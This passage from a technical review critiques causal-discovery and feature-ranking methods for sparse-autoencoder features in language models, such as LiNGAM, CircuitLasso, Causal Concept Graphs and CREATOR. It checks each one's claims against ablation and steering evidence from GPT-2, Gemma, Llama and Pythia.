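InterpBench could provide such evidence. A researcher could run LiNGAM without the layer order and count how many of its arrows point the right way, and how many connect attention heads in the same layer, which cannot affect each other. The researcher would have to reduce each head's output to one or a few numbers, because LiNGAM treats every variable as a single number. The experiment would have limited practical value because the layer order is always available, but it would show whether real activations fit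 LiNGAM's assumptions closely enough for its test of direction to work.

### Sentence features in GPT-2

Yin and colleagues then applied CircuitLasso to SAE features in real models, where the correct answer is unknown. Their first case study used GPT-2 small and CoLA, a collection of sentences from linguistics publications, each labeled as acceptable English or not. They recorded 32,768 features in each of 12 layers on 8,551 sentences. They regressed each layer's features on those of the previous layer, and the label on the last layer's features. Each regression between two layers has about a billion possible weights, and each feature has almost four times as many possible causes as there are sentences.

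To check the resulting circuits, they measured faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and should be close to 1. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit is ablated, and should be close to 0. They report that CircuitLasso's features did about as well as those chosen by SHIFT, a method from Marks and colleagues that selects features by estimating the effects of patching. This is encouraging because the ablations were done on the real GPT-2.

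However, the measurements used the same sentences as the regressions, and the regression on the last layer overfitted badly, predicting the label correctly for 95.7% of the training sentences but only 72.8% of new ones. With a penalty strong enough to remove almost all the weights, it still got 69.1% of new sentences right. The features the regression ranked highest therefore added less than four percentage points of accuracy.

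Yin and colleagues also ablated individual edges by setting weights to zero in the regression model, not in GPT-2. This shows which weights the regression relies on, but not whether GPT-2 has the same connections.

They acknowledge that some of the edges look doubtful. For example, a layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst has an edge to a layer-12 feature for words ending in "-self". They consider this edge spurious and suggest that the two ideas often appear together in the sentences. One of the CoLA sentences is "He said that himself was hungry." The edge may therefore reflect a pattern in the prompts rather than in the network, like the false arrow between f₁ and f₂ in the previous section.

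They describe another edge, from eating in layer 8 to hunger in layer 9, as apparently anti-causal because people get hungry before they eat. But the order of events in the world doesn't determine the order in which a network computes features, and a feature for eating could well help to activate a later one for hunger. Ablating the earlier feature in each edge in GPT-2 and measuring the later one would test both edges.

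### Removing gender from a job classifier

The second case study used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies, to train a classifier that predicts a person's profession. In the training set, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so a classifier can succeed by detecting gender. The test set has equal numbers of men and women in each profession, so a classifier that relies on gender does poorly on it.

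SHIFT estimates which SAE features affect the classifier, has a person pick out those related to gender, and ablates them. Yin and colleagues replaced the first step with an l1-penalised regression of profession on the features of one layer, and ranked the features by coefficient size. A person again picked out the gender features. Yin and colleagues then set these features to zero and tested the classifier before and after retraining it on the remaining ones. The runtimes are for the versions without retraining and exclude the time people spent interpreting features.

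| Model | Method | Features selected | Seconds | Accuracy | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | SHIFT | 49 | 258 | 88.5% | 93.1% |
| Pythia-70M | CircuitLasso | 41 | 37 | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SHIFT | 65 | 371 | 72.8% | 94.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | CircuitLasso | 55 | 47 | 77.5% | 95.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SHIFT | 71 | 908 | 77.1% | 96.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | CircuitLasso | 59 | 107 | 81.5% | 96.9% |

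Without correction, a classifier trained on the biased set was 62% to 71% accurate. CircuitLasso was seven to eight times faster than SHIFT and slightly more accurate. On Pythia-70M, however, SHIFT did marginally better for the demographic group with the lowest accuracy (76.0% against 75.8% before retraining). Yin and colleagues base their main claim on speed and treat the accuracy advantage as a side benefit.

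This case study comes closest to the practical use of a ranking, but it provides little evidence about interventions inside a language model. SHIFT turns the edited features back into activations, whereas CircuitLasso sets them to zero in the input to its own linear classifier. Removing a feature there changes the score by exactly the coefficient times the feature's value, so ranking by coefficient is close to ranking by the true effect on that classifier, and confounding inside the language model is irrelevant. The regression also could not have separated gender from profession by itself, because the two coincide in the training data, so a person separated them by reading the features.

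### Matching the right direction is not enough

All these experiments on real models take for granted that an SAE feature corresponds to something the network uses. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this in a toy network with known features. The network compresses 32 input features into 8 numbers and then tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx
x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x contains the true features, each zero 95% of the time, and h is the activation vector. Training gave some features more importance than others. The network learned to represent 22 of the 32 features, each with its own direction in h, and dropped the other ten.

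Bal trained two SAEs on h, each with a dictionary of 128 features. One kept 4 features active at a time and worked well, and the other kept 13 and was deliberately poor. He matched each true feature to the SAE feature with the most similar direction, counting the match as successful if their absolute cosine similarity was at least 0.90. For each pair, he presented 500 inputs containing only the true feature, ablated the SAE feature and measured the change in the output. He also steered with the SAE feature on inputs where the true feature was absent.

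In the good SAE, all 22 true features had a match, but two of the matching SAE features (9%) never became active when the true feature was present. Ablating them therefore did nothing, even though their directions had cosines above 0.999 with the true ones. In the poor SAE, 18 true features had a match, and three of the matches (17%) had the same problem.

The paper's abstract puts the share of well-matched features that were inert in a poor SAE much higher, at up to 77%. That figure comes from an earlier run, in which 17 of 22 SAE features never became active. But those 22 include matches below the 0.90 threshold, and the paper identifies only one of the 17 as above it. For features that pass the usual test, the relevant rates are 9% and 17%.

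The inert matches occur because the toy network saved space by storing some pairs of true features in opposite directions along the same line. The SAE learned one feature for each line. Because an SAE feature's strength can't be negative, it becomes active for one member of the pair and stays at zero for the other. Better training makes the directions match more closely, but it does not fix this problem.

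Ablating these SAE features had no effect, but steering them did. Forcing one to a negative value raised the output for the neglected true feature 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average. A ranking based on recorded activity gives a score of zero to any feature that never becomes active on the chosen prompts. That score is right for ablation, but a researcher looking for features to steer would wrongly discard the feature.

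Bal's study is small and has a single author. The final results come from one training run of each SAE, and the five inert matches he analyses involve only three distinct pairs of true features. The true features were independent, so the toy network has none of the confounding that makes observational scores misleading. The study tests whether similar directions imply similar effects but does not test LiNGAM, regression or mediation analysis.

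Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts, with eight positive and eight negative prompts for each. He had no true features to compare against, so he used the difference between the average activations on the two sets of prompts as each concept's direction, and lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matching features was inert. A single SAE feature was the closest to eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal leaves open whether the poor results are due to the SAE or to his rough estimates of the concepts' directions.

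## Causal graphs fitted to real language models

The true causal graph of a real language model is unknown, but a researcher can still check a fitted graph by changing the network. If the graph has an arrow from one feature to another, ablating the first should change the second. In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) fitted a causal graph to features of image classifiers, using data from runs in which they zeroed each feature at random with a probability of 10%. They took the arrows from the order of the layers. More recent studies of language models learn the arrows from runs without such changes, and have much weaker evidence that the arrows are right.

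### Causal Concept Graphs

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) tried to map how concepts inside the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium influence one another during reasoning. They used 300 questions from each of three datasets: ARC-Challenge (school science), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps) and LogiQA (logic problems). For each dataset, they averaged the layer-12 activations over the tokens of each question and trained a small SAE on the averages. Each SAE had 256 features, with exactly 13 active on each question.

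They kept the 64 features that were active most often and fitted a linear model that predicts each feature from the others:

C ≈ CW

C has one row per question and one column per feature, and the entry wᵢⱼ of W is the weight of the arrow from feature i to feature j. The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights and another on cycles. The resulting graphs have 226 to 260 arrows, about 6% of those possible.

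All 64 features come from the same layer, so no arrow can represent one feature affecting another within a forward pass. The features with many arrows might still matter most for GPT-2's answers, but testing this would require intervening on GPT-2.

### An ablation inside the fitted model

Meherab and colleagues select the features with the most outgoing arrows and test this choice with a measure they call the Causal Fidelity Score. It starts from an "ablation effect" for each feature i:

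Δᵢ = average over j of Σₙ |(CW)ₙⱼ with feature i set to zero − (CW)ₙⱼ|

Here n runs over the questions, and j runs over the features that i points to with a weight above 0.01. The quantity that changes is CW, the fitted model's prediction. Written out, it is

(CW)ₙⱼ = cₙ₁w₁ⱼ + cₙ₂w₂ⱼ + … + cₙ₆₄w₆₄ⱼ

Setting feature i to zero removes the term cₙᵢwᵢⱼ and leaves the others as they were. Since the activations are never negative, the whole expression simplifies to

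Δᵢ = (average weight of i's arrows) × (sum of i's activations over all questions)

Both factors are known before any ablation, and GPT-2 never runs with a changed activation. Suppose a feature has two arrows, with weights of 0.3 and 0.1, and its activations add up to 200. The formula gives it an ablation effect of 0.2 × 200 = 40, even if removing it from GPT-2 would change nothing. The formula also leaves out longer paths through the graph, because the features downstream of i keep their recorded values.

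The score compares 20 selected features with 20 random ones. For each pair, it divides the selected feature's Δ by the random feature's and caps the ratio at 10. It then averages the capped ratios across pairs.

| How the features were selected | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most outgoing arrows | 5.65 |
| Largest variance in activation ("ROME-style") | 3.38 |
| Largest activation | 2.48 |
| At random | 1.03 |

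These numbers don't measure influence in GPT-2, so they can't support Meherab and colleagues' conclusion that activation size is a poor proxy for causal influence, though that conclusion may be true. They show that features with many arrows in W also have large weights in W after those weights are multiplied by the features' activations. A feature with no outgoing arrows gets a Δ of zero, and selecting by the number of arrows avoids such features.

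Meherab and colleagues report that many ratios reach the cap because randomly selected features often have no outgoing arrows. The formula then divides by a floor of 0.001, so the feature in the example would get a ratio of 40,000, which the cap cuts to 10. If half of the 20 random features had no outgoing arrows, the score could reach 5.65 with the other ten ratios averaging 1.3. Meherab and colleagues call the reported score a lower bound because the cap reduces it, but the size of an uncapped ratio would depend on the arbitrary floor. They also suggest drawing the random features only from those with outgoing arrows, which would be fairer and would probably lower the score.

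The random baseline is another reason for doubt. It is 1.032 with a standard deviation of 0.034 in all three datasets, which is hard to reconcile with random features that often have no arrows. Comparing random features with each other would sometimes pair one that has arrows with one that has none, and a single capped pair out of 20 adds half a point to the score.

ROME's original tracing procedure corrupts a prompt and restores individual activations to see which ones bring back the right answer. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that their "ROME-style" baseline replaces this procedure with a ranking by variance. As a result, none of the methods in the comparison intervenes on the network.

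Meherab and colleagues also used the same 300 questions to train the SAE, fit the graph and compute the score. Their significance tests (p < 0.0001) cover 15 runs, with five random seeds on each dataset. The tests show that the result doesn't depend much on the seed, but they are little evidence that it would hold on new questions. LogiQA had the highest score, 5.77, although its recorded prompts contained almost no words. Meherab and colleagues attribute the short prompts to the context being stored in a separate field, but don't say whether GPT-2 received that context.

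A real test would have taken little compute. With 13 active features per question, ablating each one in GPT-2 takes at most 3,900 forward passes per dataset. The change in the answer's log-probability would give each feature's true effect, and both the number of arrows and activation size could be compared with it.

### Which penalty keeps out the cycles

Meherab and colleagues attribute their penalty on cycles to DAGMA, but the formula they print is the trace formula of NOTEARS, from Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*. The penalty in Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar (2022), in *DAGMA*, is

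−log det(sI − W∘W) + d log s

where d is the number of variables and s is a constant larger than the size of any eigenvalue of W∘W. Bello and colleagues themselves credit the trace formula to Zheng and colleagues.

The wrong label has little practical effect, since both penalties are zero exactly when the graph has no cycles. How strongly each method enforces the penalty matters more. Zheng and colleagues increase the penalty's weight until the penalty falls below a chosen tolerance, and Bello and colleagues solve a series of problems whose solutions approach a graph without cycles. Meherab and colleagues instead fix the weight at 0.05 and stop after 300 rounds of training, when the penalty is about 0.0005.

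The fitted graphs may contain cycles, even though the paper describes their penalty of 0.0005 as effectively zero. If two features point at each other with weights a and b, that loop adds only about a²b² to the penalty. A penalty of 0.0005 therefore allows a loop with both weights at 0.15, well above the paper's cut-off of 0.01 for a downstream neighbour.

When Meherab and colleagues removed the penalty, the fidelity score fell to 4.2, which they take as a sign that the penalty helps recover a plausible causal order. A simpler explanation may be that, without the penalty, the fit can keep arrows in both directions between two features, so fewer random features would be left without arrows and fewer ratios would reach the cap. The direction of the arrows is doubtful in any case, because the squared error depends on the scale of the features, as Reisach and colleagues showed for NOTEARS, and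 Meherab and colleagues don't mention standardizing the features.

The web page *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)* proposes a test that applies NOTEARS to the activations of attention heads and fully connected blocks. It gives no results, and sensibly treats the learned graph as a hypothesis to check by patching. However, its threshold for success is a structural Hamming distance below 5 from a known circuit, and a graph with no edges is within that threshold on average, with a mean distance of 3.3 across the 16 small InterpBench circuits.

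### CREATOR and LiNGCReL

*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses a method much closer to LiNGAM, called CREATOR. It is a form of causal representation learning, in which the causal variables are hidden and each recorded number is a mixture of them. CREATOR assumes that a few hidden features y follow a linear model with non-Gaussian errors, as in LiNGAM, and that the recorded vector is x = Hy for some unknown matrix H.

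These assumptions alone don't determine the hidden features, so CREATOR needs several datasets, or environments. H and the arrows between features must be the same in every environment, while the strengths of the arrows must vary enough from one to the next. The guarantee needs at least as many environments as there are hidden features. The method then works as follows:

1. Run ICA on each environment to get candidate directions. Choose the one whose values are closest to independent of the residuals when the recorded variables are regressed on it, in every environment at once.
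2. Subtract the influence of that direction from the data and repeat until every hidden feature has a place in the causal order.
3. Remove superfluous arrows by checking how the regression coefficients vary between environments.
4. Use the remaining graph to separate the features from one another as far as possible.

The first two steps extend DirectLiNGAM's test, which identifies a variable without causes, to unobserved variables. LiNGCReL, an earlier method by Jin and Syrgkanis, has the same guarantee but needs stricter assumptions. Each error term must have the same distribution in every environment, and different error terms must have different distributions.

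Chen and colleagues compared the two on simulated data with two to seven hidden features and 1,000 samples per environment, and CREATOR was more accurate. Accuracy didn't fall much when the noise was slightly non-Gaussian, almost Gaussian or exactly Gaussian, even though the theory doesn't cover exactly Gaussian noise. The non-Gaussian shape that LiNGAM relies on therefore can't have contributed much to the accuracy in that simulation.

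### The graph of a story

To apply the methods to language models, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 and DeepSeek write 900 short stories in each of three styles (news, fairy tales and plain text), which served as the environments. Every story had a background, a condition and an ending, which the researchers treated as the hidden features. They ran the stories through six open models, took the last hidden states, and compressed them to 30 numbers per story by multiplying them by random matrices.

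CREATOR and LiNGCReL each returned three unnamed features and a graph. To name the features, Chen and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict them from the models' hidden states for keywords about each part of the story. They labeled the feature that the background keywords predicted best as the background. They then used the background and condition keywords together to identify the condition, and labeled the last feature as the ending.

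They say that, by common sense, the right graph has three arrows: background → condition, condition → ending, and background → ending. The table shows how many of these each method found.

| Model | CREATOR | LiNGCReL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 1 |
| TinyLlama | 3 | 2 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-Neo | 2 | 1 |
| BLOOM | 2 | 0 |
| Total out of 18 | 15 | 8 |

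The reference graph connects every pair of features, so a method can't be penalized for adding an arrow between features that should be unconnected. A program that put the three features in random order and drew all three arrows would get nine of the 18 arrows right on average. LiNGCReL did no better than that. CREATOR did better, and it found the complete graph for three of the six models, compared with an average of one for random ordering. But all six results come from the same stories, so they are less convincing than six independent results would be.

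Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about how the models compute. GPT-4 and DeepSeek wrote conditions to fit the backgrounds and endings to fit both, so the dependence between these parts is already in the text. Any representation that preserves enough of the text would also preserve this dependence, possibly including the hidden states of an untrained network with random weights. Chen and colleagues report no test on an untrained network. Running CREATOR on one, or on simple word counts, would show how much of the agreement comes from the stories alone.

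The three features also come from the same final hidden states, so one can't act on another there. Even with the guarantee, a recovered feature may be mixed with any of its causes that also directly affects everything the feature affects. In the story graph, only the background is certain to be recovered on its own. The condition may contain some of the background, and the ending may contain some of both.

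Using CREATOR to rank features for intervention would also be difficult because its results don't identify which direction to steer along. It learns to compute each feature from 30 random mixtures of the hidden states, and many different changes to the original hidden states would produce the same change in those 30 numbers. Chen and colleagues present the case study as a proof of concept. They suggest that intervening on recovered features and checking for the expected changes could give indirect evidence that such a method works.

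### Arrows across tokens and within them

Three hidden features are far too few to describe a language model. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, work with thousands. This is the method behind the same-token arrows in *Understanding Language Models 2*, and its model is

xₜ = Azₜ
zₜ = B₁zₜ₋₁ + B₂zₜ₋₂ + … + Mzₜ + εₜ

where xₜ is the activation vector at token t and zₜ holds the hidden features. The B matrices contain the arrows from earlier tokens, M contains the arrows between features at the same token, and ε is independent noise. As in an SAE, training minimises the reconstruction error, but it also penalises the size of the estimated noise terms and of the entries in B and M.

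The noise penalty corresponds to a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Song and colleagues chose the Laplace because independent Gaussian noise of equal variance has the same distribution after any rotation, so it gives no information about which directions are the real features. LiNGAM needs non-Gaussian errors for a closely related reason.

Song and colleagues prove that the hidden features are identifiable up to their order and scale under three main conditions. The features must have a smooth joint density that is positive everywhere. Their distribution must respond to the past in sufficiently varied ways. The graph must be sparse enough that no feature has a neighbour connected to all of that feature's other neighbours. The arrows are also identifiable if any two connected features at the same token have different causes at earlier tokens. The estimate must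 also reproduce the distribution of the data with as few connections as possible.

The fitted model departs from these conditions. Song and colleagues keep only the most active features at each token and set the rest to exactly zero, whereas a density that is positive everywhere gives no special weight to zero. Their main results also use 3,072 features for activation vectors of 768 numbers, and a linear map from the larger space to the smaller one can't be inverted in general. Song and colleagues reply that sparsity can make the features recoverable anyway, citing research on sparse dictionaries, but this adds another assumption.

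### Recovery in simulations and in Pythia

On simulated data with 128 to 1,024 features and 50 million samples, the average correlation between the true features and those the method recovered was about 0.9. This correlation does not measure whether the method recovered the arrows between features. The simulated data also had the linear relations and Laplace noise that the method assumes. IDOL, an earlier nonlinear method, ran out of memory above 200 features.

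Song and colleagues did compare estimated arrows with the true ones in a smaller simulation with three features, and the estimated matrices closely matched the true matrices. But they allowed nonzero entries only below the diagonal of M, which fixed in advance which features could affect which others at the same token. The simulation therefore tested whether the method could estimate the strengths of same-token arrows when their directions were already given.

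The next test used real text with an obvious pattern. In some legal documents, "APPEALS" near the start leads to "AFFIRMED" at the end. Song and colleagues found the features for the two words and divided the coefficient between them by the standard deviation of all the coefficients in the matrix. They compared the result with a regression fitted to ordinary SAE features:

| Kind of text | SAE plus regression | Song and colleagues |
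|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.54 | 19.95 |
| XML | 0.94 | 8.63 |
| Email | 0.74 | 2.66 |

Part of this gap may come from how the score is calculated. A penalty that pushes most coefficients towards zero shrinks their standard deviation, which raises the score even if the coefficient of interest stays the same. Song and colleagues don't describe such a penalty for the baseline, so a sparse regression on the SAE features would be a fairer comparison.

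They then fitted the model to 50 million tokens of text passed through Pythia-160M, allowing arrows from up to 20 tokens back. The features scored about as well as those of standard SAEs on a benchmark of reconstruction and interpretability. One arrow across tokens ran from official words such as "senate" to formal verbs such as "deny", with a coefficient of 0.99, and another ran from nationality adjectives such as "Japanese" to nouns such as "brands", with a coefficient of 0.81. The same-token arrows they list are weaker, with coefficients of 0.23 between two kinds of legal citation, 0.16 between code tags and their contents, and 0.02 between months and full dates.

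These relations are plausible for English text. The link from nationality to noun was fairly consistent across the 20-token window, which Song and colleagues attribute to the broad and uncertain timing of such relations in real text. But an adjective usually stands right next to its noun, so a link that persists for 20 tokens looks more like the effect of a shared topic than of a grammatical rule.

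The arrows have the same problem as those in Causal Concept Graphs when read as descriptions of Pythia's computation, because all the features come from one layer. The "appeals" feature could still act through the layers above to affect whether Pythia predicts "affirmed". Ablating the feature and measuring the probability of that word would test this directly.

In a test that the paper's appendix calls "steering vector recovery", Song and colleagues took pairs of words such as "king" and "queen" or "cat" and "cats", and checked whether the difference between the two words' features was similar across pairs of the same kind. The average correlation within each category was above 0.86, which suggests that the features represent gender and number consistently. Despite its name, the test involves no steering or other intervention.

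### Direct evidence on LiNGAM

None of these studies ranks a network's features with LiNGAM and then tests the ranking by intervening on the network, though such a study may exist elsewhere. CREATOR and LiNGCReL share LiNGAM's reliance on non-Gaussian errors, but Chen and colleagues checked them against common sense about stories. Causal Concept Graphs does rank features, but with a least-squares fit that does not use non-Gaussian errors. The case for ranking features with LiNGAM therefore rests on theory and on simulations that satisfy its assumptions.

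Meherab and colleagues' data would be enough for a first test. With 64 features and one output, DirectLiNGAM would need about 90,000 regressions, which is feasible. The 300 questions are more than the minimum it needs to finish. The ablations in GPT-2 would supply the true effects. Since the 64 features share a layer, LiNGAM's total effects could include influence along arrows between them that don't exist in GPT-2. A plain regression of the output on all 64 features avoids that mistake, so LiNGAM would have to beat it to justify the extra work.

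## Observational rankings checked against real interventions

Several studies have checked scores simpler than LiNGAM's, such as correlation, regression coefficients and average activity, against real interventions. Guo and colleagues made the most thorough comparison, covering five observational scores, gradient attribution and real interventions on four language models. They also worked out why a score based on observed activations can disagree with a gradient.

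### Why recordings leave the effect open

Take one layer and collect its activations at every token position after the first into a single long vector H. The output F(H) is the log-probability of the correct answer, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1 within each task. An intervention adds an edit Δ(H) to the vector. In steering the edit is the same for every prompt, whereas in an ablation it depends on how active the feature is. The gradient attribution, averaged over prompts, is

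α = average of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

where ∇F(H) holds the derivative of the output with respect to each activation.

Recordings give the value of F only at the activations that occurred. Suppose a layer has two activations, a and b, and three prompts give the values (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) with outputs of 2, 4 and 6. The function F = 2a fits these data, but so do F = 2a + 5b and F = 2a − 5b, because b was always 0. Steering b up by one unit would change the output by 0, 5 or −5, depending on which function the network computes, and no score calculated from the three recordings can distinguish these cases.

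Guo and colleagues prove the general version. Let V be the span of the differences between recorded activation vectors. Adding to F a linear function that is constant along V leaves all the recorded outputs unchanged but changes the effect of an edit that points partly outside V. If the average edit has any part outside V, the recordings are therefore compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. No correlation, regression coefficient or other number computed from the same recordings can then determine the effect.

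In their experiments, more than 99.9% of the steering edit's length lay outside V for a typical feature. They compared prompts in groups of at most 11, so V had at most ten dimensions, while the models have 768 to 4,096 activations per token position. The small groups partly explain the result, since adding prompts enlarges V. But to cover every dimension, the prompts would have to outnumber the activations, as they must for an ordinary regression on a complete layer.

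The proof also allows F to be almost any smooth function, so a method that assumes more can avoid its conclusion. LiNGAM assumes that every variable has its own error term, so the activations vary in every direction and V is the whole space. A sparse regression selects the explanation with the fewest weights, which is F = 2a in the example. Each answer is reliable only if its assumption holds, and LiNGAM's fails when one feature exactly copies another.

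### Why a regression and a gradient disagree

A correlation doesn't predict how far the output will move. To get a prediction, Guo and colleagues regress the output on a feature's strength and multiply the slope by the average size of the edit. If ρ is this prediction, its distance from the gradient attribution splits exactly into three terms:

ρ − α = s + c − e

- The Stein residual s is the error from using the slope of a straight line through the recorded points instead of the average slope of F at those points.
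- The omitted-variable term c is the influence of other activations that vary along with the feature but that the intervention leaves alone.
- The edit–gradient covariance e is nonzero when the size of the edit and the sensitivity of the output vary together across prompts. It is zero for steering, because the edit is fixed.

They give a small example of each. The table adds the change in F when someone carries out the whole intervention.

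| Recorded activations | Output F | Intervention | Regression ρ | Gradient α | Actual average change | Term responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | s = −2 |
| (X, X), two activations that are always equal | x₂ | add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | c = 1 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | set to zero | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | e = −0.5 |

In the x³ example, the line through the two recorded points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. The H = (X, X) example is the earlier case of two equal activations, where the regression attributes x₂'s effect to x₁.

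Regression does better in the ablation example. Half the prompts have an activation of 2, where the slope of the output is 1, and the other half have an activation of 0, so ablation doesn't change them. The gradient predicts a change of −2 for the first half, or −1 on average across all prompts. But the output, x²/4, flattens as x approaches zero, so the true change is −1 for those prompts and −0.5 on average, exactly as the regression predicts. A gap between ρ and α therefore doesn't always mean the regression is wrong, and only real interventions can show which is closer to the true effect.

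### Predicting the effect of one feature

Guo and colleagues used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a published SAE of between 16,384 and 131,072 features at one layer. The eleven tasks include naming capitals, giving antonyms, completing a sentence with the right name and subtracting two-digit numbers. They chose features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others. Within each task, they compared only prompts with the same answer and number of tokens, because otherwise the regression would mostly have picked up differences between answers and prompt lengths.

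The main observational score is FDFI. It fits one regression of the output on several hundred features and transforms the features to make them uncorrelated. It then measures the importance of each transformed feature and maps that importance back to the original features. Features that pass a significance test become candidates. There was enough data to analyze 756 feature-task pairs.

For these candidates, the median attribution was 4.6% of the regression coefficient on GPT-2, 3.2% on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.8% on Gemma-2-9B, so the regressions overstated the effect of steering by a factor of roughly 20 to 35. Errors in sign and order matter more for a ranking than errors in size. The coefficient and attribution had opposite signs for 22% to 36% of the candidates, but noise explains many of these cases. Of the 141 candidates whose coefficient and attribution both clearly differed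 from zero, 27 had opposite signs.

Next they steered 380 features with large regression coefficients, moving each by a quarter of its standard deviation. The attribution predicted the response better than the coefficient in all 380 cases. This is a weak test, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step, and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. Larger steps are more informative. When the step was as large as the feature's highest recorded activation, the attribution had the right sign for 95% to 98% of the FDFI candidates, compared with 65% to 83% for the coefficient. At five times that size, for most candidates, the response differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size.

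Ablating single features gives a test that does not depend on the choice of step size:

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, regression | Correlation with measured effect, gradient | Correlation with measured effect, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

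The regression's 17% to 35% is far below the 50% that guessing would achieve because the regression reads only the last token of the prompt. If a feature is inactive there, the regression predicts no change, and Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. A regression on a feature's average activity over the prompt rarely has this problem. Yet on three of the models, its predictions had the opposite sign to the gradient attribution for 34% to 54% of the candidates, which is close to guessing. On Llama the figure was about 16%. The averaged regression is a fairer comparison, but Guo and colleagues tested it only against the gradient attribution, not against the measured ablations.

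### Picking the top feature

A researcher with time for one test wants to know which feature has the largest effect. Guo and colleagues counted how often each score ranked the feature with the largest steering response first, across the 28 combinations of model and task with at least two FDFI candidates. Choosing at random would succeed in 3.3 of the 28 on average.

| Size of the steering step | FDFI score | Regression coefficient | Gradient attribution |
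|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 4 | 2 | 28 |
| Highest recorded activation | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Twice the highest activation | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Five times the highest activation | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The observational scores did no better than chance at any of these sizes. However, all the candidates had already passed FDFI's test, so the counts show only that the scores cannot rank these candidates by effect. They do not show whether the candidates have larger effects than the features FDFI rejected.

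The counts also depend on how one measures the response. The table uses the response per unit of steering. For the total response when each feature is moved by five times its own highest activation, the coefficient succeeds in 8 of the 28 combinations and the attribution in 10. The attribution has some unfair advantage under both measures, because it comes from the same prompts as the measured responses.

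### Choosing a set of features

The comparison on held-out prompts avoids that overlap by testing features on prompts that weren't used to select them. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, six selection rules each chose up to ten features. Guo and colleagues ablated each set of features together and measured the average absolute change in the answer's log-probability. One rule uses the difference in a feature's average activity between prompts with high and low outputs, which closely resembles the method *Qwen-Scope* describes for choosing features to steer.

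| Selection rule | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Combinations where attribution did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | 0.47 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 0.31 | – |
| FDFI | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 23 of 28 |
| Difference in average activity | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 24 of 28 |
| Correlation | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 28 of 28 |
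| Regression coefficient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 28 of 28 |

Attribution outperformed correlation, the rank test and the regression coefficient by a wide margin, but its lead over FDFI is less certain. Across all four models, attribution led FDFI by 0.49, with a 95% interval of −0.18 to 1.44 when allowing for variation between tasks. On Gemma-2-2B, the FDFI sets had the larger effect, at 0.72 compared with 0.51 for attribution.

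The observational rules also differ greatly in performance. The regression coefficient did worst, probably because a slope per unit tends to be largest for features that barely vary, and ablating a feature that is rarely active changes little. FDFI did best of the five on every model except Llama. It is the only one that accounts for many features together, which fits the argument that a score should adjust for correlated features. But it also had more data, using the 7,063 selection prompts while the other rules had at most 160 prompts per task.

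This test favours attribution in one respect. The attribution rule searches for the set with the largest summed effect, so its features tend to push the answer in the same direction. The observational rules ignore direction, so their sets can mix features that raise the answer's probability with features that lower it. Such a set can have a small total effect even if every feature in it matters. The set totals also don't reveal the effects of individual features, which a researcher who plans to test features one at a time would want to know. Guo and colleagues include no randomly chosen sets, so it is unclear how far the totals for correlation are above chance.

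They planned the small steering steps and the single ablations in advance. They designed the larger steps, the top-feature counts and the comparison of sets after seeing their overall results, so those parts are exploratory. The study covers one layer per model and short answers with a known correct wording. They did not test LiNGAM or the product of coefficients from mediation analysis. The poor results for single-feature regressions therefore don't show how well those methods would do, though they do show that gradient attribution is a strong baseline.

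### Features that look right and do little

Guo and colleagues found that a feature's activity is a poor guide to its effects. They cite other studies in which evidence from a feature's activity rarely coincided with evidence from its influence on the output, including *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*, by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025).

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested this on the name task in GPT-2 small. He trained an SAE and picked out fifteen features that were each much more active, by 30 to 50 units, when a particular name was the right answer than when it was the repeated, wrong one. Ablating one feature lowered the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by about 0.7, from an average of 3.73. With all fifteen ablated together, the model was still right on 98% of the prompts.

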